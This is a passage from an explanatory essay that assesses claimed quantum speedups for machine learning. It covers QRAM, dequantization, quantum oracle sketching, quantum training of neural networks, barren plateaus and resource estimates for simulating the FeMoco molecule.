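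A passive QRAM would avoid the objection, but nobody knows how to build a large one. It could not correct errors, because error correction requires outside intervention. With a billion entries, each component would therefore need an error rate of around one in a billion, about a million times lower than good physical gates achieve. The signal would also have to pass between the unprotected memory and the main computer's logical qubits without losing its quantum state. Jaques and Rattew examined every proposal they could find, and each fell short in at least one respect.

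Small QRAMs, holding tables of about 30,000 to 30 million bits, are useful in factoring and chemistry, where researchers already count all the resources each lookup uses. *From Bits to Qubits* mentions an intermediate design in which only the classical processing grows with the size of the memory, and says it deserves more research. But this design would still need classical processors that could be used to solve the problem directly.

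### Ewin Tang's classical algorithm

For a while, the best candidate for an exponential speedup in machine learning was a quantum recommendation system. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented it on 29 March 2016, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). The data is a large table with a row for each user and a column for each product, and most of its entries are unknown. The method assumes that people fall into a small number of groups with similar tastes. The table is then close to a much simpler one, called a low-rank approximation, in which the large entries in a user's row are good recommendations. The quantum algorithm draws one of these entries at random, favoring the largest, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. The classical methods known at the time needed time proportional to the number of users and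 products.

This algorithm met all of Aaronson's conditions. It outputs a single recommended product, so there is no readout problem. Kerenidis and Prakash also described exactly how to store the data so the computer could load it quickly.

Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, had set out to prove that no classical algorithm could keep up. Instead, she found one that could. It uses the same data structure, which works like this for a user whose ratings are 3, 1, 1 and 5:

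- The squares of the ratings, 9, 1, 1 and 25, are at the bottom of a tree.
- Each point above them holds the sum of the two numbers below, so the next level has 10 and 26, and the top has 36.

A quantum computer uses these sums to prepare its state. It gives the first qubit amplitudes of √(10/36) and √(26/36), then splits each part in the same way. But a classical computer can use the same sums to pick a product at random. It goes left with probability 10/36 and right with probability 26/36, then repeats this one level down. It picks the product rated 5 with probability 25/36, the same as if it had measured the quantum state. For a billion products, this takes 30 steps.

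Tang combined this kind of sampling with a method from 1998. Her algorithm picks a fairly small number of rows, favoring those with large entries, and finds the main patterns of taste from those rows alone. It then draws a product from the simplified version of the user's row without writing out the whole row. Its running time, like that of the quantum algorithm, grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Researchers now use the term dequantization for finding a classical algorithm that nearly matches a quantum one, given comparable access to the data.

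Aaronson had noticed a simpler case in 2015. A quantum algorithm for sorting data into clusters seemed exponentially faster than classical ones, with a running time proportional to 1/ε. But under the conditions that made the data easy to load, classical random sampling could do the same task in time proportional to 1/ε², so the speedup was at most quadratic.

Tang's first version was far too slow for a practical recommendation system. Its running time grew roughly as the 12th power of k and the 12th power of 1/ε, so ten groups and an error of 10% would contribute a factor of 10²⁴. She expected later work to reduce these exponents. Both algorithms also assume that the company already knows a fixed share of everyone's preferences, an assumption she called impractical. Her work nevertheless changed the standard of comparison, because a quantum algorithm that gets its data from a convenient structure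 now has to beat a classical algorithm that samples from the same structure.

### What survived

Tang and others soon dequantized more algorithms for low-rank data, including a quantum version of principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most. In October 2026, *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, by Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, showed how large a gap remains for dense matrices. The paper measures the difficulty of a matrix by a number ρ, which is large when the matrix has many important directions. Quantum algorithms with QRAM need about ρ queries to the data, while the best dequantized algorithms need about ρ⁴. The team proved that for some matrices no classical algorithm can do much better than ρ⁴. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof, and the researchers checked it.

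The crossover times of Babbush and colleagues suggest that a quartic speedup is large enough to be useful. But this speedup is measured in queries, with each query counted as one step. For the hard matrices in the proof, a system with a million unknowns has a ρ of around 1,000. The quantum computer needs about 1,000 queries and the classical one about 10¹², enough to read the whole matrix. If the QRAM is active, each quantum query involves all 10¹² entries, so the 1,000 queries take 10¹⁵ operations, a thousand times more than reading the matrix classically. Preserving the quartic speedup would require a passive QRAM that needs few resources per query.

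Some exponential speedups also remain. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a proof of an exponential speedup, measured in queries, for certain sparse systems of equations. Another exists for Forrelation, the task of determining how closely one list of numbers matches the Fourier transform of another. For one version of this problem, a classical computer needs close to √N steps, while a quantum computer needs about log N if it can load both lists quickly. The Fourier transform mixes all the entries together, so sampling a few of them reveals very little.

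Researchers have also proposed using HHL to train neural networks, whose matrices are dense and keep changing, but these proposals face the same problems of loading data and reading out answers.

### Quantum oracle sketching

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to load data without a QRAM. The team included Hartmut Neven, John Preskill and other researchers at Google, Caltech, MIT and Oratomic. Their computer takes in one randomly chosen example at a time, adjusts its qubits slightly, and discards the example, so it never stores the data.

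The simplest case is a hidden list of N bits, where a query has to flip the sign of the amplitude at every address holding a 1, as in the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm. A sign flip is a phase rotation of 180 degrees, and Zhao and colleagues build it up in small steps. Suppose the list has 1,000 entries and the computer receives a million random examples, each consisting of an address and its bit. Whenever the bit is 1, the computer rotates the phase at that address by 0.18 degrees. Each address comes up about 1,000 times, so the rotations add up to about 180 degrees wherever the bit is 1. This count varies by around 32 either way, which gives an error of about 6 degrees. The result is an approximate query, with none of the examples still stored in the machine. The method is called quantum oracle sketching, because computer scientists call a device that answers queries an oracle.

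Using random examples could destroy the superposition, much as noise does. In general, random rotations of this kind would need about N² examples for each query, which would wipe out any advantage. Zhao and colleagues need about N/ε examples per query for a total error of ε, because rotations at different addresses do not affect one another and so the errors do not build up across the list.

Most algorithms make more than one query. With Q queries, each may contribute an error of only ε/Q, so each needs NQ/ε examples, and the total is

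NQ²/ε

Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in general. They also extended the technique to vectors, sparse matrices, and data that is noisy or changes over time.

The method gets answers out by measuring many copies of the solution state in randomly chosen ways and storing the results as ordinary data. This produces a compact classical model that can label any number of new examples without the quantum computer. The model is small because it answers only one kind of question and does not contain the original data.

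#### The theorems about machine size

The theorems cover three tasks: solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and reducing each item to a single number by principal component analysis. For items with D features each, such as the words that may appear in a review, the number of qubits the quantum computer needs grows as a power of log D. A classical machine with memory proportional to D^0.99 cannot do these tasks from a similar number of examples. If the data keeps changing while the right answer stays the same, the number of examples a classical machine that small needs grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size.

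The proof is about how much a machine can remember. In the hard cases, the useful information is scattered over blocks of about N examples, and a machine with a memory of S bits can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. With M examples, it passes through M/N blocks and collects at most SM/N bits. If the task takes Q_C classical queries, the machine needs about that many bits, so

M × S ≥ N × Q_C

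up to constant factors. The quantum computer uses about NQ² examples. A classical machine that sees the same number therefore needs a memory of at least Q_C/Q². For Grover's problem, Q_C is about N and Q about √N, so the ratio is 1 and the theorem gives no advantage. For Forrelation, Q is a small constant and Q_C can be close to N, so the classical machine has to store nearly everything.

Unlike most claims of exponential speedup, this one does not depend on an unproven assumption about what classical computers can do. It would hold even against a classical machine with unlimited time between examples. But the hard cases are artificial, since the proof uses data with a Forrelation problem hidden in it. Zhao and colleagues reply, correctly, that a classical method that works on all suitable data has to handle these cases too, but someone with a specific task, such as classifying film reviews,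 only needs a method that works on that kind of data.

#### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues tested for the same advantage on real data, using a standard collection of film reviews, which a program has to label as positive or negative, and the gene activity of about 68,000 human blood cells. They compared the memory each method needed for a given accuracy, counting logical qubits for the quantum computer and stored numbers for the classical methods. The quantum computer needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical methods that store the whole dataset needed about a million times as much memory, and streaming methods, which discard each example after use as the quantum method does, needed about ten thousand times as much. The team found similar advantages on newsgroup posts and drug discovery data.

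The small number of qubits follows from a formula. For N reviews, D different words and at most s non-zero entries in any row or column of the table, labelling one new review takes

2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

logical qubits, with each logarithm rounded up. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and an s of 30,000, for example, that is 36 + 15 + 4 = 55.

These results come from numerical simulation, not from running the algorithm on a quantum computer. Circuits on around 60 qubits are too large to simulate directly, but Zhao and colleagues had proved that the quantum algorithm approaches the exact solution if it has enough examples and time. They therefore calculated the exact solution on an ordinary computer and credited the quantum algorithm with its accuracy. This method is reasonable for comparing memory, but it provides no evidence about speed.

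The classical memory requirements are also far below what a phone has. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and ten thousand times 60 is about 2.4 megabytes.

The team used general-purpose classical programs in the comparison and left methods tailored to each dataset for future work. They did try two more sophisticated streaming programs that learn which words or genes matter most and track those exactly. These raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes but by only 0.2 points at the largest, so the gap in memory remained.

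#### How long it would take

Loading the data takes time at least proportional to its size. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data has a comparable running time in theory, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster.

A rough calculation suggests it would be much faster. For a list of a million bits, an algorithm with 100 queries and a total error of 10%, the formula gives 10¹¹ examples. If each rotation takes 20 Toffoli gates of 170 microseconds, the run lasts about 11 years. The list would fit into 125 kilobytes of ordinary memory. Many of the rotations can happen in any order, so a larger quantum computer could do some in parallel, but that would use up part of the saving in qubits.

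The example above takes 2 × 10¹² Toffoli gates, about 300 times as many as Gidney's method for breaking RSA-2048, and the qubits have to last through all of them. This casts doubt on Zhao's suggestion, in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, that these applications will probably come before code-breaking because they need fewer than 60 logical qubits instead of about a thousand. Better circuits may reduce the gate count. Zhao and colleagues have not yet estimated the total computing resources needed for a real dataset.

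The claim that attracted the most attention, also from this article, is that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. Zhao adds that this would also require a universe-sized dataset and a correspondingly long time. A computer that processed a billion examples per second would need 10⁷¹ seconds to process 10⁸⁰ examples, about one per atom, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

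### Does this kind of memory limit AI?

AI developers run short of memory. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes roughly 1.6 terabytes for the parameters and the extra numbers that the training method keeps for each one. All of these have to be in expensive, fast memory next to the processors, and moving them in and out often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Quantum oracle sketching saves a different kind of memory, the space a machine needs to extract one simple pattern from a large stream of data. Developers of language models already process their data as a stream, one batch at a time, and keep the text on disk. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Once the data is stored, a classical computer can reread it as often as necessary, and the theorems no longer rule out a classical solution.

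The method also needs far more examples than a language model gets. Each entry in the list above appeared about 100,000 times, but developers typically show a model most of its training text only once or a few times.

The same compression probably could not shrink a language model's parameters. The models in the theorems can be small because each holds a single linear rule, such as a weight for every word in a review. A language model has to hold an enormous number of separate facts and patterns, and no quantum method can store a billion independent bits in 60 qubits and return them all. Zhao says that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models. At least one published commentary makes the same point and stresses that the advantage is in memory, not speed.

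The best use may be in experiments that produce more data than anyone can store. Zhao's example is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which generates petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. A small quantum computer could in principle extract a pattern from the full stream, but it would have to process the data as fast as it arrives. A petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, and even under the optimistic assumptions of Hoefler and colleagues, a quantum computer performs only 100,000 logical gates a second on each qubit.

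## Could a quantum computer train a neural network?

A neural network learns in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In 2020, Gabor and colleagues suggested that a quantum computer might perform all the steps in superposition, which would greatly shorten training. They called this the "Holy Grail" of quantum AI, but none of the methods in their survey could do it. Two other approaches have received more attention. In one, a quantum computer calculates how an ordinary neural network would change during training. In the other, a quantum circuit with adjustable settings replaces the network.

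### Turning training into linear equations

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes the first approach. It proposes using HHL, the quantum algorithm for linear equations. Gradient descent is usually not linear, because the slope of the loss depends on squares, products and higher powers of the parameters, so the paper uses a technique called Carleman linearization to make HHL applicable.

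Suppose a network has one parameter, u, and each training step replaces u with 0.5u + 0.1u². The technique treats u² as a second unknown, v. The next value of v is the square of 0.5u + 0.1u², which is 0.25u² + 0.1u³ + 0.01u⁴. Dropping the last two terms leaves two linear rules:

new u = 0.5u + 0.1v

new v = 0.25v

Starting from u = 1, the original rule gives 0.6, 0.336, 0.179 and 0.093. The linear rules give 0.6, 0.325, 0.169 and 0.086. Adding u³ as a third unknown would bring the two sequences closer together.

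At each training step, the method assigns an unknown to every parameter, every product of two parameters and every product of three, so a network with d parameters needs d + d² + d³ unknowns per step. It then links each step to the next in a single system of linear equations whose solution describes the whole course of training. For a billion parameters and 100 steps, the system has about 10²⁹ unknowns. No classical computer could store them, but a quantum computer could hold them as the amplitudes of 97 qubits.

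HHL then solves the system, and repeated measurements of the final step give the trained weights. If the equations are suitable, the running time grows only as a power of log d, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to d. But the quantum running time still grows at least in proportion to the number of training steps, unlike in Gabor's shortcut, where extra steps would add no time.

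### Sparsity and stability

The network has to be sparse, with nearly all of its weights equal to zero, because loading the weights and reading them out would otherwise take too long. Each parameter's update must also depend on only a few other parameters, because HHL slows down if the rows of the matrix have many non-zero entries.

Ordinary networks do not start out like this, so Liu and colleagues first train a dense network on a classical computer, then prune it by setting the smallest weights to zero, and only then use the quantum computer. Even if everything worked, the speedup would apply only to the training after pruning. The initial dense training, usually a large part of the total computation, would take as long as before.

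Training also has to be stable, or dissipative, meaning that small errors shrink from one step to the next. The example above is stable because each step roughly halves u. If the factor were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the gap between the exact and the linear version would grow from 0.03 after two steps to 0.25 after three and 1.4 after four. A network is fully stable only if the step size is small and the loss curves upward in every direction, like the inside of a bowl.

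Liu and colleagues checked this on image-recognition networks, using classical computers throughout. They kept only the largest 10% of one network's 7 million parameters and tracked an estimate of the error as training continued. The estimate fell at first, then grew exponentially as the directions in which the loss curved downward became dominant. Their remedy is to read out the weights and reload them every 100 steps, which resets the error but loses some accuracy. For a network with 103 million parameters, they measured only the curvature just after pruning.

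The error estimate also left out directions in which the loss is nearly flat, which the paper calls "extremely abundant". Errors in a flat direction neither grow by themselves nor fade, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that training classical networks may be a main application of quantum computers. They thought a classical algorithm was unlikely to match theirs, because equations of this general type can encode any quantum computation. Harrow and colleagues made the same argument for HHL. It has the same weakness here, since a neural network's equations may be quite different from the ones that encode quantum computations. Work on quantum training algorithms has continued, for example in *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (2026).

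### What the method would cost

Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, calculated when this method would overtake a classical computer. They considered 100 training steps with 2,048 images per step, and assumed that only 100 weights are non-zero. They made the comparison three times, including more of the costs each time:

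| Costs included | Classical competitor | Parameters at the crossover | Time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum solver alone | classical solver for the same linear equations | about 10³ | about 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Solver, loading and readout | the same | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Whole training pipeline | ordinary gradient descent | about 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds |

The first row is less promising than its tiny network of a thousand parameters suggests. The classical competitor has to solve the same inflated system of equations, so its running time grows with d³. Nobody trains networks that way on a classical computer. By Wolf's formulas, ordinary gradient descent would do the same 100 steps in about three minutes on the same processor, while the quantum solver would take decades.

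The second row adds the time needed to read out the weights. Each run of the quantum solver yields one copy of the final state, and measuring that copy destroys it. Finding 100 weights to a precision of 1% takes about 100³/0.01², or ten billion, copies, so the quantum computer takes ten billion times as long. Because the classical solver's time grows with the cube of d, the crossover moves up only by the cube root of ten billion, a factor of about 2,000.

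Only the third row compares the quantum method with the way people actually train networks. Writing down the linear equations requires the slope of the loss for every parameter. To find these slopes, a classical computer has to run all 2,048 images forward and backward through the network before the quantum computer can start. This takes about 1.8 million operations per parameter, so the work is proportional to d. The solver's logarithmic growth no longer helps, because the total work in the pipeline grows linearly, as it does in ordinary training.

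The remaining saving is fixed. Ordinary training calculates the slopes at each of 100 steps, while the quantum pipeline calculates them only once. On Wolf's classical processor, the 99 calculations avoided would take about 0.18 seconds per parameter. The quantum part takes nearly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds regardless of the network's size, so the time saved would match it only in a network with about 10²¹ parameters. Such a network would be ten billion times as large as one with 100 billion parameters, and all but 100 of its parameters would be zero.

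Wolf and colleagues suggest that the method might save a few orders of magnitude in a range of sizes beyond the crossover. But their formulas limit the gain for the whole pipeline to a factor of 100, because the method still needs one of the 100 slope calculations. Using more steps per run would raise this limit, but it would also move the crossover to even larger sizes, because the solver in their estimate takes time proportional to the square of the number of steps.

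The linear growth would disappear if a short formula could generate the slopes on demand, as it might for a system with simple local rules. No such formula exists for an ordinary network because its slopes depend on its training data.

The results also depend heavily on r, the number of non-zero weights. The solver's time grows with r² and the number of copies with r³, so the total time grows with r⁵. Ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to d, so the quantum part grows more slowly only if r grows more slowly than the fifth root of d, which is about 160 for 100 billion parameters. If the network keeps 10% of its weights, as in Liu's tests, Wolf and colleagues find no crossover once they include readout. Liu's smaller network would have 700,000 non-zero weights, and reading them out by this method would take about 3 × 10²¹ copies.

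A more basic objection is that training only 100 weights is trivial for a classical computer. If pruning has already determined which 100 remain, it can ignore the others too.

### How fair the estimate is

Several of Wolf's assumptions favor the quantum computer. The classical processor does 10⁹ operations a second, about a millionth as many as a modern AI chip. Each T gate takes 10 nanoseconds, less than a hundredth of the time that Google's Willow chip needs for one round of error correction. Magic states are always available with no overhead, and each query to the matrix takes a single T gate. Unsuccessful runs are not counted. The training is also perfectly stable, which Wolf and colleagues call an unnatural requirement for typical networks.

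Other assumptions put the quantum computer at a disadvantage. Wolf and colleagues used an older solver because it was the only one with a detailed published cost estimate. Its running time grows with κ²/ε², where κ is the condition number and ε the allowed error. The solver that Liu and colleagues had in mind grows with κ × log(1/ε). With Wolf's values, a κ of 202 and an ε of 0.01, the newer solver would be roughly 400,000 times faster, all else being equal. The crossover would then fall to about 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters and 13 million years. Replacing the slow classical processor with a modern AI chip would raise the crossover back to about 10²¹ parameters.

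The comparison leaves out parallel processing on both sides. This mostly favors the quantum computer, because developers already train networks in parallel. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a 65-billion-parameter language model whose training took about a million chip-hours but finished in 21 days because it ran on 2,048 chips. Nobody has shown how to split one run of a quantum linear solver over many machines, but separate quantum computers could prepare the ten billion copies at the same time, because the copies are independent of one another.

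Even if ten billion quantum computers ran the newer solver, one for each copy, each would need more than a decade to run 100 training steps for a network with 100 billion parameters. This assumes 170 microseconds per gate, as Babbush and colleagues did. By Wolf's formula for ordinary training, one modern AI chip at full speed would finish the same 100 steps in about five hours. Better solvers and readout methods will probably lower the estimate, but the gap is too large for any plausible improvement in hardware alone to close.

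### Quantum circuits as neural networks

The second approach uses a variational circuit, often called a quantum neural network, instead of solving linear equations. Some gates in the circuit rotate the qubits by angles that represent the input data. Other gates rotate them by adjustable angles, which act as the network's parameters. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times and averages the measurements. A classical computer then compares the average with the desired output and adjusts the parameters.

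The smallest example has one qubit that starts at 0 and one gate that rotates it by an angle θ. If a reading of 0 counts as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1, the average is cos θ. To find out how the output changes with θ, the machine measures it at two other angles:

slope = (cos(θ + 90°) − cos(θ − 90°)) / 2 = −sin θ

This is called the parameter-shift rule, and it works for many larger circuits too. But it requires running the circuit at two extra settings for every parameter. An ordinary network gets the slopes for all its parameters from one backward pass, which takes about twice as long as running the network forward.

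If a circuit has a million parameters and is run 1,000 times at each of two settings per parameter, one training step takes two billion runs for a single training example. At 100 microseconds per run, that step takes more than two days. By comparison, developers of language models process millions of tokens in every step.

### Barren plateaus

Large variational circuits also have a more fundamental problem. Suppose a circuit has n qubits, each with its own rotation, and the output is the product of all n readings. The average output is then

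cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

Training usually starts from random angles. The squared sine and cosines each average ½, so the variance of the slope is (½)ⁿ. For 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Since each run returns only +1 or −1, it takes around 10¹⁵ runs to distinguish such a slope from random noise. At 100 microseconds per run, measuring the slope for one parameter would take about 3,600 years.

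In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues described this problem, called a barren plateau, for much more general circuits. The variance of the slope shrinks at least as fast as 1/bⁿ, where b is greater than 1 and depends on the circuit. The loss is almost flat nearly everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The slopes are tiny even on a perfect machine, so better hardware does not solve the problem.

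Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, trace the problem to the size of the space the circuit works in. The output of a variational circuit measures the overlap between the input state and the measured quantity after the circuit has transformed that quantity. For n qubits, both belong to a space with 4ⁿ dimensions, or about 10³⁰ when n is 50. Two objects that point in random directions in such a large space hardly overlap.

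Researchers have found many ways to avoid barren plateaus. In the example, they could measure only the first qubit instead of multiplying all the readings. The average output is then cos θ₁, and the variance of its slope is ½ no matter how many qubits there are. But the other qubits have no effect on the output, so a classical computer can leave them out.

Cerezo and colleagues found the same trade-off in realistic circuits with entangled qubits. They looked at eleven families of circuits proven to have no barren plateaus. In each family, the part of the computation that affects the output takes place in a much smaller space, whose size grows only as a power of n. Researchers can usually identify this space from the proof, so a classical computer can do the calculation there.

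A circuit might have 1,000 qubits in a line and ten layers of gates between neighbors. If its output depends on one qubit, only the gates that can influence that qubit matter, and they involve at most 20 qubits. The state of 20 qubits has about a million amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can easily store.

A quantum computer may still be needed to measure the input if the input is itself a complicated quantum state. But these measurements happen once, before training, and the rest is classical. For data such as text or images, there is usually no quantum state to measure.

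Cerezo and colleagues present the finding as a pattern across known cases, not as a theorem. They construct a circuit that has no barren plateau and still seems hard to simulate, though they call it highly contrived. Well-chosen starting angles might also keep training away from the flat regions, and a classical simulation can be too slow in practice even if its running time grows only as a power of n. Later work has mostly supported the pattern. Quantum convolutional networks were once a favorite because they avoid barren plateaus. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google's AI and quantum laboratories, reports that these networks can effectively be simulated classically, given suitable measurements of the data.

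### How quantum models compare with classical ones

Many experimental papers give a much more optimistic impression. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) looked at 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported the opposite.

They then ran their own tests of 12 influential quantum models, chosen by a partly random procedure, on 160 small datasets that required sorting items into two classes. For comparison, they tested standard classical methods with no special refinements, such as a simple neural network and a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between two classes. They searched systematically for good settings for every model. They simulated the quantum models on classical computers, with at most 18 qubits and no noise.

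The classical models performed better overall. Surprisingly, almost all the quantum models did especially badly on the easiest task, in which a straight boundary separates the two classes. Models that combined a quantum circuit with a classical network performed about as well as the classical network alone.

The most revealing test was to remove the entanglement. Without it, a classical computer can simulate the circuit at any size, so any quantum advantage should disappear. Most models did just as well without entanglement, and some did better.

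Bowles and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why their results differ from the literature. In it, classical models have an average accuracy of 65% and quantum models 55%, with some variation. Each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum designs, publishes the best, and compares it with a single classical model. The published averages would be 74% for the quantum models and 65% for the classical ones, even though nobody was dishonest.

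The choice of data can mislead too. Researchers often use a famous collection of handwritten digits but shrink the images to fit on a few qubits. At four by four pixels, about 70% of the test images also appear among the training images, so a model can score well by memorizing. Many papers also use only two of the ten digits, and a straight boundary separates 0 from 1 with nearly 100% accuracy.

The study can't show how well much larger quantum models would perform, and Bowles and colleagues don't claim that it does. But all three had positions at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to make quantum models look bad. The classical models they used for comparison were also fairly weak. Anyone claiming that quantum models are useful for AI would have to show that they beat the best classical systems, which are far stronger.

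### Small quantum language models

Some researchers have built quantum circuits into language models. *Bridging Classical and Quantum Computing for Next-Generation Language Models* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines a small quantum circuit with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A classical program first turns the text into a long list of numbers. The model compresses this list to one number per qubit, typically 4 to 16 numbers, and each number sets the angle by which its qubit is rotated. The transformer's usual attention mechanism, which calculates how the words relate to one another, runs alongside the circuit.

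Another small network then sets the weight of the quantum side, from 0 (purely classical) to 1 (purely quantum). The circuit has up to 20 layers, but the model uses fewer for simple inputs, partly to avoid barren plateaus.

Pan and colleagues tested the model on sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), which is an easy task for modern AI. They claim competitive performance and more efficient use of quantum resources, which is a much weaker claim than that the model beats a classical one.

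The classical half could account for most of the model's performance, which complicates any comparison. A fair test would replace the circuit with a classical component of the same size and train the model again. The results of Bowles and colleagues suggest that this would probably make little difference. A laptop can also easily simulate 16 qubits, so a model of this size can show that a quantum circuit fits into a language model, but not that the circuit gives the model an ability that classical hardware lacks.

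### Generative quantum advantage

The strongest evidence for quantum models comes from a Google experiment on generating data. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) set out to combine learning with the kind of sampling that random circuits had shown to be hard for classical computers. Their quantum model takes a string of bits and returns another at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. It has to learn these probabilities from examples.

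Circuits whose outputs are hard to simulate also tend to be hard to train. Huang and colleagues designed their model so that small parts of the circuit can be trained one at a time, which avoids barren plateaus. A classical computer can do this training efficiently, but producing new strings from the trained model appears to require a quantum computer.

This is consistent with what Cerezo and colleagues found. Their argument covers circuits whose output is an average, which is what training normally uses. A classical computer may be able to calculate the averages needed for training without being able to sample from the full distribution.

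The circuits are shallow but need many qubits. Google's chip had only 68, so the team used a mathematical equivalence to represent shallow circuits of up to 816 qubits as deeper circuits on the chip. For their largest result, equivalent to 34,304 qubits, they reinterpreted data from an earlier random-circuit experiment on 67 qubits. Despite the noise, the quantum model did much better than current classical models on the score that researchers use for random circuits.

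But the team defined the distribution using the same kind of quantum circuit that then learned it. If the standard assumptions about complexity are right, classical models had to learn patterns that no classical computer can efficiently reproduce. The result is a valuable existence proof, because many researchers had doubted that a quantum model could be both easy to train and hard to simulate. It does not show that a quantum model would be better at generating text or images, where classical models already work very well.

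McClean helped write both this paper and the 2026 review, which acknowledges that "a substantial gap to practical applications remains" and that it is an open question whether any natural dataset has patterns that a simple quantum model can explain. Huang and colleagues also used their method to find shorter circuits for simulating physical systems, on up to 40 qubits. This application may be more useful, but mainly to people who already have a quantum computer.

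### The case for waiting for larger machines

Tomašev and colleagues do not think theory can settle the question. Classical neural networks also looked unpromising in early theoretical work, and researchers learned what these networks could do only by training large ones. Quantum circuits may need the same kind of experimentation, which has barely begun because quantum computers are still too small.

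They also argue that a quantum network never has to be worse than a classical one. In principle, any classical network can be translated into reversible logic gates, which a quantum computer can run. Researchers could then add quantum gates that initially do nothing and continue training. Training would use the new gates if they helped, and otherwise the network would be as good as before.

This is true of what the network can compute, but not of its speed. A network with 100 billion parameters does about 100 billion multiplications for each token. Under the optimistic assumptions of Hoefler and colleagues, a quantum computer would do 10,500 multiplications a second, so it would take about 110 days to produce one token, even if it had enough qubits to hold the calculation. The added quantum gates would have to be extraordinarily useful to make up for that delay.

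The comparison with early neural networks is only partly convincing for the same reason. Small neural networks did useful work in the 1990s, such as reading handwritten digits, and they improved as ordinary chips became faster and cheaper. Small quantum models have so far performed worse than standard classical methods, and each training step takes more computation as the circuits grow. They could still do well on some natural task that nobody has tried, most likely one whose data comes from a quantum system, since the model then shares structure with what it is learning.

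## Indirect routes: materials, data from physics, and AI that improves quantum computers

Quantum computers are most likely to help with problems in quantum physics, and the most useful of these concern molecules and materials. Better materials could make AI chips or their electricity cheaper, and accurate data about materials could be used to train classical AI models. Both routes are slow and uncertain. AI systems are already improving the software and designs of quantum computers.

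### Why chemistry suits a quantum computer

The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, sulfur and molybdenum atoms in the enzyme nitrogenase, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. According to *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026), the usual model has 76 orbitals, which are regions around the atoms that electrons can occupy. Each orbital can hold two electrons, so recording which spots are filled takes 152 qubits. The electrons' joint state can have up to 2¹⁵² amplitudes, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, far too many for a classical computer to list.

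The input is small by comparison. A table of at most 76⁴ entries, about 33 million, describes the interactions between the electrons, and researchers can compress it considerably. The output is a single number, the lowest energy the electrons can have. Loading the data and reading out the result, which make most proposals for quantum machine learning impractical, are therefore manageable here.

Chemists need that energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy differences. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted rate about fivefold. The quantum calculation goes like this:

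1. A classical computer works out a rough guess at the lowest-energy state, and the quantum computer prepares it.
2. The quantum computer imitates the molecule's electrons and finds their energy by phase estimation, as HHL does with eigenvalues. This takes about πλ/(2ε) steps, where ε is the allowed error and λ measures the overall size of the energies in the table.
3. The operator repeats the run if necessary. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) gives the chance of hitting the lowest energy as the squared overlap between the guess and the true state. If that chance is 50%, two runs are enough on average.

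The benchmark rules in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) imply that λ for FeMoco is at least 19 hartrees, a unit of energy used in chemistry. With λ at 19, limiting the error to a thousandth of a hartree takes about 30,000 steps.

### What a useful simulation would take

The estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco has fallen from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million, according to Anthropic figures in The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. At 170 microseconds per gate, the time Babbush and colleagues assumed, the running time would fall from about 270 years to 16 hours.

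The latest estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about the hardware. The first three rows come from *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026), which recalculates an earlier estimate by Low and colleagues and then simplifies the circuits. The last row comes from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026). FeMoco-54 is a smaller model with 54 orbitals.

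| Model and design | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| FeMoco-76, surface code | 4.37 million | 8.71 hours |
| FeMoco-76, simplified circuits | 4.37 million | 7.81 hours |
| FeMoco-54, surface code | 3.22 million | 2.73 hours |
| FeMoco, cited by Khattar and colleagues | about 200,000 | under a day |
| FeMoco-54, cat qubits | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

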